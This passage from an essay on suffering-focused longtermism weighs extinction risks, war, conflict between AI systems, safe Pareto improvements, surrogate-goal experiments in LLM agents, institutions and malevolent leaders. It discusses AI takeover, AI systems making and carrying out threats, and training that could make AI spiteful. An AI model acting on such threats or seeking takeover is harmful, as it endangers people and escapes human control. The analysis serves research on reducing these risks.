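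Suppose, for illustration, that a well-aligned AI would cause 1 unit of suffering, an AI with arbitrary goals 10, and a near miss 100. Each future that alignment research moves from arbitrary goals to success then has 9 fewer units of suffering, and each one it moves to a near miss has 90 more. One near miss would cancel the benefit of ten successes, so the research would reduce expected suffering only if fewer than one in eleven of the futures it changed became near misses.

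Gloor expects most flawed attempts at alignment to produce about as much suffering as an AI with arbitrary goals, and only a few unlucky ones to be exceptionally bad. He thinks researchers can make those few less likely by building systems that people can correct, and by not trying to write a full account of human values into early designs. He expects alignment work to be neutral or slightly good for downside-focused agents if researchers focus little on the worst outcomes, and very good if they focus on them a lot.

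### Another species on Earth

If humans died out for reasons other than AI, other animals would probably survive, and one of them might eventually build a spacefaring civilisation. In the essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik guesses that the chance of this is about 10%. Evolution took some 400 million years to get from early insects and bony fish to humans, and he thinks life on Earth has about a billion years left. If a pathogen killed only humans, evolution would continue from a much later stage than early insects and bony fish. The survivors would include whales and dolphins, some of which have brains nearly as large for their body size as ours.

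Time alone may not be enough for another species to develop a spacefaring civilisation, however. Dinosaurs existed for at least 135 million years without, as far as we know, developing a civilisation, and it is hard to imagine an underwater species keeping written records. The apparent absence of aliens also suggests that some steps towards a spacefaring civilisation are very improbable. Tomasik suspects that humans have already passed most of those steps. If so, a new species would have to repeat some of them.

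Tomasik thinks our successors could well be less compassionate than we are, because humans value compassion highly and a random species would probably care more about something else. Simon Knutsson, who also writes about reducing suffering, suggested to him that any species able to settle space must first have learned to stop fighting. Tomasik replied that such a species might keep the peace through authoritarian rule or strong loyalty within a group, neither of which requires concern for outsiders.

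At a probability of 10%, the quality of these successors makes little difference to the calculation unless they are much worse than us. If they would do as much harm as humans, the threshold for a one-point rise in expansion falls only from 1.23% to 1.11% in the running example. They would have to do ten times as much harm as humans for survival to become neutral. They would also start millions, perhaps hundreds of millions, of years later, and a delay that long could put an appreciable part of the space humans might have settled beyond their reach.

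### Aliens

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that pessimists should think better of human survival because others, including aliens, might settle space if humans don't. Our considered values probably depend partly on human culture and human brains, so alien civilisations are likely to share fewer of them. Someone who expects human expansion to be bad should therefore expect alien expansion to be even worse.

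Their formula also covers aliens whose interests are so foreign that they create less of anything we care about, good or bad. Suppose an agent expects human expansion to contain 40 units of value and 60 of disvalue, for a net harm of 20. Suppose also that alien expansion would contain half as much in total, with a ratio of value to disvalue that is half as good. It would then contain 12.5 units of value and 37.5 of disvalue, for a net harm of 25. If there is a 50% chance that aliens would settle the space after our extinction, extinction has an expected harm of 12.5. The agent should then regard survival as worse than extinction by 7.5 units, rather than by the 20 it seemed before counting aliens.

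The same example gives a strict negative utilitarian less reason to change their mind. If only suffering counts, human expansion produces 60 units of harm and alien expansion 37.5, so alien expansion is now less bad than ours. On this view, a 50% chance of alien settlement offsets about 31% of the harm from human expansion, compared with about 63% for the milder pessimist. Optimists could change their minds in either direction, since alien expansion might be bad or might only be less good than ours.

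The argument makes survival look less bad to a pessimist, but survival becomes good only if other settlers would do enough extra harm to outweigh the chance that they never arrive. If there is a one-in-four chance that others would settle the space humans would have settled, they would have to do more than four times as much harm as humans. The suffering-focused critics doubt that we know enough to say they would. Humans are our only example of a species that might settle space, and we have both widened our moral concern and created factory farming. If altruism develops from cooperative habits that natural selection favors, aliens may have about as much of it as we do. They might also arrive billions of years later and reach less of the space we could have settled.

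People also disagree about how crowded the universe is. Some longtermists' best guess is that if humanity never expanded, other civilisations would take 84% of the resources we would have used, or 64% on conservative assumptions. These figures depend on a contested view in decision theory that your choices are evidence of what exact copies of you elsewhere will choose. Up to a point, a universe with more civilisations contains more of these copies, so the calculation gives it more weight. People who consider only what their own actions cause conclude instead that most of the space would stay empty.

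At 84%, with aliens as harmful as humans, the threshold for a one-point rise in expansion falls from 1.23% to about 0.2%. If aliens were 20% worse than us, human survival would be slightly beneficial. But if the space would stay empty, the threshold doesn't change. Because the answer depends so heavily on a dispute in decision theory, the possibility of aliens gives a pessimist a good reason to be less confident that survival is bad, but only a weak reason to think it is good.

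### Wild animals on an Earth without humans

If humans went extinct, most of the suffering in nature would continue, because many wild animals would still die young and painfully. In an appendix on what would happen if humanity never left Earth, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that our main effect on wild animals so far has been to reduce their numbers by destroying habitat. Someone who thinks these animals' lives are bad on balance may therefore welcome humanity's survival if it stays on Earth. Humans might also learn to improve the lives of the remaining animals, as they already do by vaccinating some against rabies. If most wild lives are good, the loss of habitat is instead a reason against human survival.

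The critics consider the chance to reduce wild-animal suffering one of the strongest reasons for a suffering-focused agent to support human survival, but they doubt that people would help on a large scale. Conservationists would resist, and even many ethical vegans reject interfering with nature. Expansion could also spread wildlife, or detailed simulations of it, far beyond Earth. A one-in-a-million chance of filling a million planets like Earth with wild animals adds as much expected suffering as one more Earth, enough to cancel the benefit of ending all wild-animal suffering here. This case for survival is therefore strongest for agents who are almost certain that humans will stay on Earth or will never take wildlife into space.

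### Ranking the risks by their effect on expansion

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik uses rough numbers from a 2008 survey to make a ranking. He assumes that humanity would have an 80% chance of expanding into space if it avoided the catastrophe in question, and the same chance if it recovered from one. He also assumes that 5% of catastrophes that kill over a billion people without causing extinction would permanently prevent recovery. For AI, he treats the survey's 5% risk of extinction as a risk of takeover by a system that would have a 70–90% chance of expanding.

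| Risk | Chance of over a billion deaths | Chance of extinction | Effect of full prevention on the probability of expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% | +4.2 points |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | +1.9 points |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 1% | +1.2 points |
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% | +0.2 points |
| AI takeover | — | 5% | −0.5 to +0.5 points |

The top row is especially doubtful, since Shulman does not consider nanotechnology a large extinction risk. The order of the first four rows is more reliable than the numbers, because it is the same when measured per catastrophe avoided. By the survey's medians, extinction would follow about half of the nanotechnology disasters that kill over a billion people, but only a fifth of the engineered pandemics, a tenth of the nuclear wars and a hundredth of the natural pandemics. Together, the rows for engineered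 pandemics and nuclear war add about three points, which is close to the top of the range that Gloor's recovery estimate implies for a 20% chance of catastrophe.

Preventing extinction raises the probability of expansion less if another species could replace humans, which probably widens the gap between nanotechnology weapons and pandemics. A pathogen could kill every human and leave other mammals alive, while some nanotechnology weapons might destroy most life on Earth and with it the chance of a successor. Someone who thinks expansion is bad therefore has more reason to worry about the side effects of work to prevent engineered pandemics than of work to prevent nuclear war, and very little reason to worry about work to prevent natural pandemics. Work on AI risk changes the probability of expansion so little that that person's verdict will depend mostly on how much suffering human and AI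 settlers would each cause.

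## Reducing war and conflict between AI systems

Almost all longtermists want to prevent large wars. A large enough war could end civilisation, so agents who think expansion is bad have to ask whether the benefits of peace outweigh the added chance of survival. Tomasik's change of mind about catastrophic risks, in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, depended on his answer to this question.

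### From war to an AI race

Tomasik's original argument, from 2013, is that disasters that kill millions of people tend to cause conflict among the survivors. War then leads governments to spend heavily on new technology, take risks to get it first, and distrust the rivals they would need to cooperate with. He cites nuclear weapons as a precedent. The United States built the first ones during the Second World War, in a project that needed over 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 money. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China followed during the Cold War, and India, Pakistan and Israel started their programmes after conflicts with their neighbours.

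Tomasik expects governments to treat advanced AI in much the same way, since whoever builds it first might be able to take over the world. A slow and cooperative project could include many people's values, including concern for powerless digital minds. A government in a race would build whatever worked and give it that government's goals. He guesses that a future shaped by such a race might be 10%, 50%, 100% or even 1,000% worse than one shaped by caution. He doesn't derive these figures, and the range is so wide that we can learn little from it beyond the direction of the effect.

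Some consequences of a catastrophe could instead reduce the risk of conflict. An economic collapse might slow technology down and give people more time to think about its dangers. A shared disaster can also bring rivals together, as when governments founded the United Nations after World War II. Tomasik considers these possibilities but gives them less weight, because wars usually lead to more wars. He also thinks today's world is unusually humane and peaceful by historical standards, so a catastrophe that reshuffled its politics could easily leave it worse.

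This argument leaves out extinction. Because some catastrophes could kill everyone, by July 2015 he had added a note withdrawing his support for efforts to reduce any extinction risk other than AI.

### A test for preventing a war

Tomasik gives no formula for weighing the two effects, but we can generalise the earlier calculation for engineered pandemics. Suppose a war would permanently end civilisation with probability *e*, and would otherwise make the future *m* times as bad. If we set the expected harm without the war at 1, the expected harm with it is (1 − *e*)*m*. Preventing the war therefore helps someone who wants to reduce suffering only if

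*m* > 1/(1 − *e*).

If the war would make the future 10% worse, so that *m* is 1.1, prevention helps as long as *e* is below about 9%. If the war would make the future twice as bad, prevention helps as long as *e* is below 50%. The test assumes that survivors would be as likely to expand as a civilisation that had never fought, and that nobody else would settle the empty space. It also leaves out the suffering of the war, which is enormous by ordinary standards but small compared with the suffering a settled galaxy could contain.

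The *m* used in the test should be smaller than Tomasik's figures for a race, because war only raises the chance of a race, which might happen anyway. Suppose the chance of a race is 40% in peacetime and 60% after a war. If a race would make the future twice as bad, expected harm is 1.4 without the war and 1.6 if civilisation survives it, so *m* is only 1.14. The table shows how much difference this makes.

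| How much worse a race makes the future | Highest *e* if a race happens only after a war, and always does | Highest *e* if war raises the chance of a race from 40% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 33% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 1,000% | 91% | 28.6% |

If companies and governments would almost certainly race anyway, war makes even less difference. If a race doubles the harm and war raises the chance of one from 90% to 95%, *m* is about 1.03, and prevention helps only if *e* is below 2.6%. War could also make the future worse in ways unrelated to AI, such as by putting dictators in power or leaving people too frightened to care about strangers. An agent who expects such effects should use a higher *m*.

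The 2008 Global Catastrophic Risks Survey, which Tomasik used for his ranking, gives a rough idea of how high people who had thought about the subject then believed *e* to be. By its medians, one in ten nuclear wars that kill over a billion people would lead to extinction, so *m* would have to exceed about 1.11. The median probability of a nuclear war killing over a million was 30%, and counting all of those wars lowers *e* to one in thirty and the threshold to about 1.03. For wars of all kinds, the median probabilities were 98% for over a million deaths, 30% for over a billion and 4% for extinction. The threshold is then about 1.04 for wars that kill over a million and 1.15 for wars that kill over a billion.

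With the table's figures of 40% and 60%, preventing a nuclear war that would kill over a billion people passes the test if a race would make the future twice as bad, but fails if a race would make it only 50% worse. Adding a 5% chance that the survivors never recover raises *e* from 10% to 14.5%, and prevention then fails in both cases. The survey is also old, and dividing one median by another only loosely indicates what any respondent thought about the ratio.

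For the largest engineered pandemics, the same survey implies an *e* of about 20%. Prevention would pass only in the bottom row of the table, and a pandemic would probably do less than a nuclear war to start an AI race between governments. Tomasik's reason for changing his mind is therefore good for engineered pathogens. It is weaker for nuclear war, because the chance of extinction is lower and the link to an AI race is more direct. His note, however, covers every extinction risk except AI.

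War-prone worlds may have worse futures than average, as Trammell argues. This does not by itself change the verdict here, because the test compares a world that has the war with the same world without it. If that world's future is three times as bad as the average, both sides of the comparison triple. A lower *m* could change the verdict, and *m* may be lower for war-prone worlds because they might well have had an AI race even without a great-power war.

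### How the war is prevented

A treaty that makes two governments trust each other has benefits even if they would never have fought. Suppose the chance of a war is 10%, *e* is 10%, a race doubles the harm, and the chances of a race are again 40% in peacetime and 60% after a war. If the treaty lowers the chance of war to 9% and the chance of a peacetime race to 39%, expected harm falls by about 0.7%. More than nine-tenths of that reduction comes from the lower chance of a peacetime race. The treaty would still be beneficial if *e* were 50%, although averting war would then offset much of the benefit.

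By contrast, a technical fix that only stops accidental missile launches has to be judged by the effects of preventing war alone. Baumann notes that efforts to prevent nuclear war might also improve political stability around the world, which suffering-focused people have separate reasons to want. How much a given project does this is an empirical question. If two projects avert the same number of wars, an agent who thinks expansion is bad could still find one good overall and the other bad.

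Tomasik's 2013 argument does not cover shelters or space colonies meant to help people recover from a disaster. These lower *e* without preventing any conflict, so for a pure negative utilitarian they have the unwanted effect of making survival more likely while barely improving the quality of the future. He adds that they might encourage people to take more risks. He preferred working directly on international cooperation and on compromise over AI, because this serves the goal more directly and leaves less doubt about whether the overall effect is good or bad. He also held that nobody should ever support catastrophes, even if the calculation favoured them, because so many people care deeply about preventing them.

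### Why capable AI systems might still fight

War between states matters to this argument mostly through its effect on AI, but AI systems could also come into conflict with each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines conflict broadly, as any outcome that is not on the Pareto frontier when the parties' interests partly overlap. An outcome is on the Pareto frontier if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Handing decisions to AI systems will not necessarily move people closer to that frontier, and it could make conflicts start faster and grow larger.

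*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) defines costly conflict as an outcome that every party likes less than some other available one. It is puzzling that clever agents would ever fight in this sense, because rational parties ought to find the better outcome and agree on it.

Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives an example of what rivals could gain by compromising. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering those ecosystems contain. The two sides are racing to control the first advanced AI, and each has a 50% chance of winning. The winner will control all the space it can ever reach. If complete victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, fighting has an expected value of 50 to each side. But they could agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the ones the ecologists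 care about least, and to replace others with lifelike robots or simulations without the suffering. Each side might value that outcome at 60.

Bargaining can fail when the two sides disagree about who would win a war. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. If both know they are evenly matched, each expects 30 from fighting, so any division that gives each side more than 30 is better for both than war. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each expects 60 from fighting, and no division of the territory can give both that much. Talking may not help, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. AI systems might avoid this problem by inspecting each other's code, or by agreeing to accept the result of a simulated war if both trusted the simulation.

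Even with perfect information, a deal may collapse if one side cannot bind itself to keep it. A state that expects its rival to grow stronger might attack now, since the rival could break any agreement later. Advanced AI systems may be much better than governments at making binding promises, for example by creating a subordinate system with instructions that others can check. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that this ability could make conflict less likely or more likely. Two systems could each promise to cooperate if the other has made the same promise, but they could also each commit to a demand that the other will never accept.

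Even well-intentioned AI systems could make incompatible demands, because there may be several reasonable ideas of a fair division, and systems that different companies trained separately could end up with different ones. Some agents might also prefer fighting to any compromise. Tomasik imagines one that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. To this agent, a 50% chance of using all available matter is worth twice as much as a guarantee of half the matter, so it would rather risk a fight than split the matter evenly. He thinks such agents are rare.

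In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni adds that training could produce AI systems that want to harm others, either unconditionally or in revenge. Evolution seems to have produced vengefulness in humans because it was useful in some conflicts, and training might select for it for similar reasons. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its researchers had been testing whether AI systems become spiteful after training on games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, but had not yet published the results.

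### When threats are carried out

The conflicts that worry suffering-focused people most involve threats. A threat works best if the target gives in, because the threatener then gets what it wants without spending resources to cause harm. But the target has to believe the threat, so the threatener may commit in advance to carrying it out. A target that expects many threats may commit in advance to never giving in. If each commits before learning what the other has done, the threatener has to carry out the threat even though nobody gains from it.

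Threats against an agent with altruistic values could be especially terrible. In Gloor's example, a rival threatens an AI that shares human values. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks such threats, whether from powerful AI systems or people using them, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. This is a judgement about possible mechanisms, and nobody has data on how often advanced AI systems would make or carry out such threats.

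### Safer ways to bargain

Safe Pareto improvements are one proposal for making conflict less harmful without deciding who should win. They change how agents bargain so that every party is at least as well off, however they would have bargained otherwise. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) gives the example of two countries that both claim a seaway newly opened by melting ice. If both send their navies, they fight a damaging war. They can instead agree beforehand to play a harmless "token game" and let its result determine what they do in the real dispute.

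Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, analyze a version of Chicken in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. A rational second player would never concede, since swerving always gives that player more. But conceding creates a total of 8 to share, whereas the best total otherwise is 6. The players therefore commit to having the second player concede after some results of the token game and to dividing the 8 between them.

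| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

When the first player dares and the second swerves in the token game, the second player concedes in the real one and receives 3 of the first player's 8. When both dare, they randomize, fighting for real with a probability of 5/12 and otherwise both swerving, so each expects −2 instead of −9.

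Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the players' incentives stay the same. Each should choose as before and expect the other to do so too. They don't have to agree on what would have happened in the original game, because every possible result is at least as good for both players in the token game as in the original.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players destroy some of their own resources or sell an outsider a contract that depends on the result. With outside contracts, a safe improvement exists in almost every game except those in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In experiments on randomly generated games, payments between the players were particularly effective at making such improvements more common and larger. But real agents may play the two games differently. A government that would swerve when it stands to lose 9 in a clash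 might feel bolder when it stands to lose 2, even though it has no mathematical reason to.

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, describe a businessman, Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and Alice burns the money, Bob is unharmed.

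The researchers tried to build this behaviour into language models, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. Telling a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Two other methods were about equally good at making the model respond the same way to both kinds of threat. One was to train the model further on suitable examples. The other used three separate prompts, in which the model first checks for a threat to burn money, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version. The last prompt leaves out the original threat, so the model cannot dismiss it as harmless.

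The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. But the models could only give in or refuse, and the training experiments used GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. The results are therefore weak evidence about how a powerful AI would bargain over something that matters to it. Alice would also have to believe that the agent cares about the burned money. If it cares equally about both threats, she has no particular reason to switch. Making the agent less willing to give in to ordinary threats would encourage her to switch, but could backfire if she failed to notice the surrogate goal.

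AI systems might not adopt these methods on their own, even though they would benefit. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni warns that AI systems, or the people directing them, could lock in commitments that rule out such improvements, or could weaken other parties' reasons to agree to them. The Center on Long-Term Risk began drafting policies for AI companies in 2025 and planned to turn them into concrete requests in 2026, while studying when its own efforts might make safe improvements less likely.

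AI companies in a race tend to neglect precautions against unlikely disasters, because such precautions don't make their products better at everyday tasks. DiGiovanni thinks agreements between companies could ease the competitive pressure and also make their systems less likely to have incompatible standards for bargaining.

### Whether peace makes expansion likelier or only larger

The Center on Long-Term Risk regards more cooperative AI as valuable to everyone who wants to shape the distant future. Someone who thinks expansion is bad can agree only if peace between AI systems doesn't lead to too much additional expansion.

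In Tomasik's example of the ecologists and the welfarists, the future includes expansion whether one side wins outright or the two compromise. The same is true of many conflicts between AI systems, since the winner would usually settle space anyway. In such cases, peace doesn't change the probability of expansion, so it has no survival side effect. But compromise changes what settled space contains. If the two sides have equal power, fighting would leave 50% of the wild-animal suffering in expectation, while compromise would leave 40%, or one-fifth less.

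That figure depends on the two sides being equally strong. Tomasik accepts that bargains reflect power, so a small group concerned about suffering would gain less. If they had a 1% chance of winning, a deal might remove 3% of the suffering instead of an expected 1%, leaving only about 2% less suffering than there would be without the deal. He has strong reservations about space settlement but is willing to let others pursue it, and hopes that in return they will take precautions against suffering.

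Peace could still make expansion more likely in some cases. A war before anyone had left Earth might destroy every system capable of leaving, or rivals might keep shooting down each other's spacecraft. A peace agreement would remove both obstacles. But it could also slow expansion, because rivals who trust each other have less need to grab territory first and could agree to leave some of it alone. There is little basis for saying which effect is larger.

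Peace has a more predictable side effect on scale, because war destroys resources and would leave the winner with less to build with. Suppose that conflict would leave a share *k* of the reachable resources unused and make the future *m* times as bad per unit of remaining resources. Total harm after the conflict is (1 − *k*)*m*, compared with 1 under peace, so peace reduces harm if *m* exceeds 1/(1 − *k*). This is the war test with *k* in place of *e*, because for someone minimising expected harm, losing 5% of the resources for certain is equivalent to a 5% chance of losing them all. If conflict would both destroy that 5% and have a 1% chance of ending all expansion, *m* would have to exceed about 1.06.

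A short war early in a civilisation's expansion would probably waste very little. By Bostrom's arithmetic, even a million-year delay would reduce what the civilisation could achieve by only about 0.1%. A permanent standoff between hostile powers across many galaxies could waste far more resources, but many of them would go into weapons and defences rather than lie idle. If sentient programs operated those weapons, using these resources would still cause suffering, so they should not count towards *k*.

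Peace looks least attractive to a suffering reducer when neither party cares about suffering. A safe Pareto improvement benefits the parties to the bargain, but not necessarily the digital minds they use as tools. Suppose that two indifferent AI systems would cause 100 units of suffering if they used all their resources in peace. A war that wasted 5% of the resources would reduce this to 95, but the fighting and any threats carried out would add some suffering. Peace would be slightly worse than war if they added 3 units, for a total of 98, but much better if they added 20, for a total of 115.

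For this kind of agent, the value of peace depends on whether conflict causes more suffering than the wasted resources would have caused. There is good reason to think it could, because suffering inflicted to make a threat credible is likely to be far more intense than suffering that occurs as a by-product of work. If it were 100 times as great for the same resources, carrying out threats with 0.05% of all resources would add about 5 units of suffering, enough to cancel the reduction from a 5% loss of resources. An agent who shares the Center's view that threats are among the main sources of expected suffering should therefore welcome peace between AI systems, while one who thinks nearly all suffering will be a by-product of ordinary work has less reason to.

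Surrogate goals largely avoid the problem. Alice loses $100 whether she burns it or spends it on advertisements. Similarly, an AI system that carried out a surrogate threat would use about as many resources as if it had carried out the original one. This would spare the victims without giving anyone more resources to expand. Upside-focused agents would usually prefer a settlement that also saved the resources, since they would count the larger civilisation as a further benefit.

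## Better institutions and safer leaders

Lasting peace depends on institutions, and Baumann expects almost all longtermists to count better political systems among their priorities. A better system can mean a government that manages risk more competently, coordinates better with other governments, pays more attention to beings who cannot vote, or is harder for a tyrant to capture. Someone who thinks expansion is bad may welcome some of these changes and have doubts about others.

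### Competence at managing risk

Competence is the hardest case, because much of the work of a government competent at managing risk is averting catastrophes. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate how much more the United States could do. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which officials already apply to road safety and pollution, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI disaster, 5% for full-scale nuclear war and 3% for an engineered pandemic. Together these imply a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade.

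They propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms-control agreements and research on AI safety. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that it would lower the decade's risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and that 0.5 points is a better estimate. Even the smaller reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation, which they value at $646 billion on cautious assumptions.

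A global catastrophe is existential, in Ord's sense, only if it destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do this, but so would a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a permanent takeover by AI. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war this century at only 0.1%, a fiftieth of his figure for full-scale war. Shulman and Thornley do not estimate how much their package would lower existential risk or extinction risk, so we need further assumptions to find its effect on expansion.

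Suppose first that every catastrophe the package averted would have permanently ruled out expansion, and that a world that avoids catastrophe has an 80% chance of expanding. Reducing catastrophic risk by 0.1 percentage points then raises the probability of expansion by 0.08 percentage points. To break even in the running example, the package must cut harm by about 0.1%, or by about 0.5% under the higher estimate.

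These are upper limits, because many nuclear wars would leave survivors who recover, and an AI that took over might expand anyway. Suppose the package reduces the three dangers in proportion to Ord's figures, and an AI that took over would be as likely to expand as humans. Suppose also that all the averted pandemics would have prevented expansion, but only one in fifty of the averted nuclear wars would have. The probability of expansion then rises by only about 0.014 percentage points, and the threshold falls to 0.017%. On the higher estimate, the figures are 0.07 percentage points and 0.09%.

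The package itself might produce this improvement. If war raises the chance of an AI race from 40% to 60%, and a race doubles the harm, averting the nuclear wars removes about 0.004% of expected harm. If AI settlers would do 24% more harm than humans, averting the AI takeovers removes the remaining 0.013%. The higher estimate gives the same 24% because it multiplies every effect by five.

That result depends heavily on how much of the package's effect comes from preventing pandemics. About $300 billion of its projected $320 billion cost would go to biological threats. If half the catastrophes it averted were pandemics, AI settlers would have to do about 2.4 times as much harm as humans for the package's benefits to equal its harms. An agent who expects AI settlers and humans to be equally harmful would need an improvement of about 0.05% from some other source to offset the net harm, or 0.24%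 on the higher estimate. For this agent, competent risk management probably does a small net harm because its effect on survival outweighs its other effects.

Shulman and Thornley also claim that ordinary cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. The most effective measures already pass a cost-benefit test, and further measures tend to reduce risk by less once those are in place. In one of their illustrations, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Safer research would halve the chance of spread, and better monitoring would halve the chance that spread leads to catastrophe. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of existential risk, but adding it after the other removes only a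 quarter of a point. This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but it doesn't establish how much more risk the second policy would remove.

If they are right, most of the survival side effect comes from protecting people who are already alive. A pessimist could avoid it only by opposing measures that benefit those people enough to justify the cost. The dispute over policies justified mainly by the distant future is much narrower. Refuges for rebuilding civilisation are the clearest example, since they mainly affect survival and would save only a small share of the people alive in a catastrophe.

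Broader kinds of competence are harder to classify. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, discuss indirect ways to reduce existential risk, such as better education, better forecasting and better decisions by powerful institutions. They find the direction of these effects clearer than their size. Many governments and charities already work on education, but long-term forecasting is fairly neglected. Forecasters who can predict when dangerous AI will arrive might also predict when companies will start to build digital minds that suffer, so their work could improve the quality of the future as well as the chance of survival. By contrast, raising health systems to the minimum international standard would affect the distant future mostly by stopping pandemics.

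### Coordination between governments

Governments that can make and enforce agreements are less likely to destroy each other or to race to build AI. In *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) recommends democracy, trade, the rule of law and greater openness between states. He cites the physicist Leo Szilard's suggestion that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity, because only they could convince its enemy that it was not planning a surprise attack.

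Treaties that ease rivalry probably affect the quality of the future more than the chance of survival, because they help even in futures where no war was coming. By contrast, the main benefit of power to inspect biological laboratories is stopping pathogens from escaping. Tomasik thinks that surveillance and stronger governments probably make space colonisation more likely by reducing catastrophic risks, and that people who care most about suffering may have mixed feelings about this.

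Some agreements could promote expansion directly. Greaves and Tarsney suggest legal frameworks that would make settling space attractive to everyone involved. They note that, on a common definition, humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe if it lived happily on Earth for hundreds of millions of years but never left, because it would have achieved so little of its potential. A pessimist can therefore support an agreement to reduce extinction risk while rejecting one to reduce existential risk in this broad sense.

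### Representation of beings who cannot vote

Institutions can give weight to animals, digital minds and people who do not yet exist. Tomasik imagines a company that trains its robots with an effective but painful algorithm. Lawmakers then restrict the algorithm to cases where the company can show an ethics committee a clear need. The robots suffer much less, and the rule has no obvious effect on whether civilisation survives, so the quality effect clearly dominates for reforms like this one.

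Representing future generations has a stronger survival effect, because most people who speak for them want them to exist. Shulman and Thornley think cost-benefit analysis should include what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, this would justify spending $1.65 billion a year, enough for extensive refuges. The rule would also count what citizens would pay to protect animals, so its overall effect depends on which causes they care about.

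One survey suggests that thinking about the future strengthens support for survival. The share of respondents who judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that nearly caused it, rose from 23% to 50% when researchers asked them to consider long-term consequences. It reached 77% when respondents were told to assume that future life would be much better than life today. An office for future generations might therefore put most of its effort into survival unless its mandate also covered how future beings would live.

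Greaves and Tarsney doubt that anyone can reliably produce lasting improvements in values and institutions. They accept that worlds of liberal democracies, surveillance states or oligarchies might all be stable, so that action now could determine which we get. But people have tried to influence values and institutions for thousands of years, in competing directions. Estimates of success rest on very subjective probabilities, and while extinction is permanent, there is no obvious way to make a good law permanent. This weakens the quality effect more than the survival effect, because an institution that lasts fifty years might prevent a permanent extinction, while its protections for digital minds might lapse before anyone builds such minds.

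### Keeping malevolent people from power

Althaus and Baumann (2020) point out in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits took part in some of history's worst catastrophes. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They call people "malevolent" if they score very high on at least some of four traits: narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends).

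Such leaders could raise extinction risk by provoking wars or taking reckless gambles in a crisis. They could also cause s-risks. A malevolent leader might be more willing to make and carry out threats, might pass that willingness on to AI systems, or might use advanced technology to inflict suffering for pleasure. In the worst case, a dictator with obedient AI and a way to live forever could rule permanently and unchecked.

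The evidence that personality has such effects is suggestive. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm, and one study found that American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. But historians may be quicker to see malevolence in leaders who did great damage. Political instability and extremist ideology may also explain more than character does. Althaus and Baumann think ideology has probably mattered much more, and they call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broad risks such as war and totalitarianism "fairly weak". They focus on personality partly because so many people already work on the other causes.

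To compare the two effects, suppose that putting a malevolent person in power adds a probability *x* that expansion never happens and a probability *y* of permanent cruel rule over an expanding civilisation. If that rule would make the future *k* times as bad as usual, keeping the person out reduces expected harm when

*k* > 1 + *x*/*y*.

If the leader is as likely to prevent expansion as to rule forever, the cruel future has to be more than twice as bad as the usual one. If the leader is twenty times as likely to prevent expansion, it has to be more than 21 times as bad. Suppose deliberate cruelty causes 100 times as much suffering as the ordinary use of the same resources. A ruler would then have to devote about 1% of all resources to cruelty in the first case and about 20% in the second.

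Nobody has good estimates of *x* or *y*, but *x* is smaller than the extinction risk a malevolent leader creates, because *x* excludes cases where a misaligned AI kills everyone and then settles space. Althaus and Baumann worry that a malevolent leader would make misaligned AI more likely by ignoring warning signs while building advanced AI.

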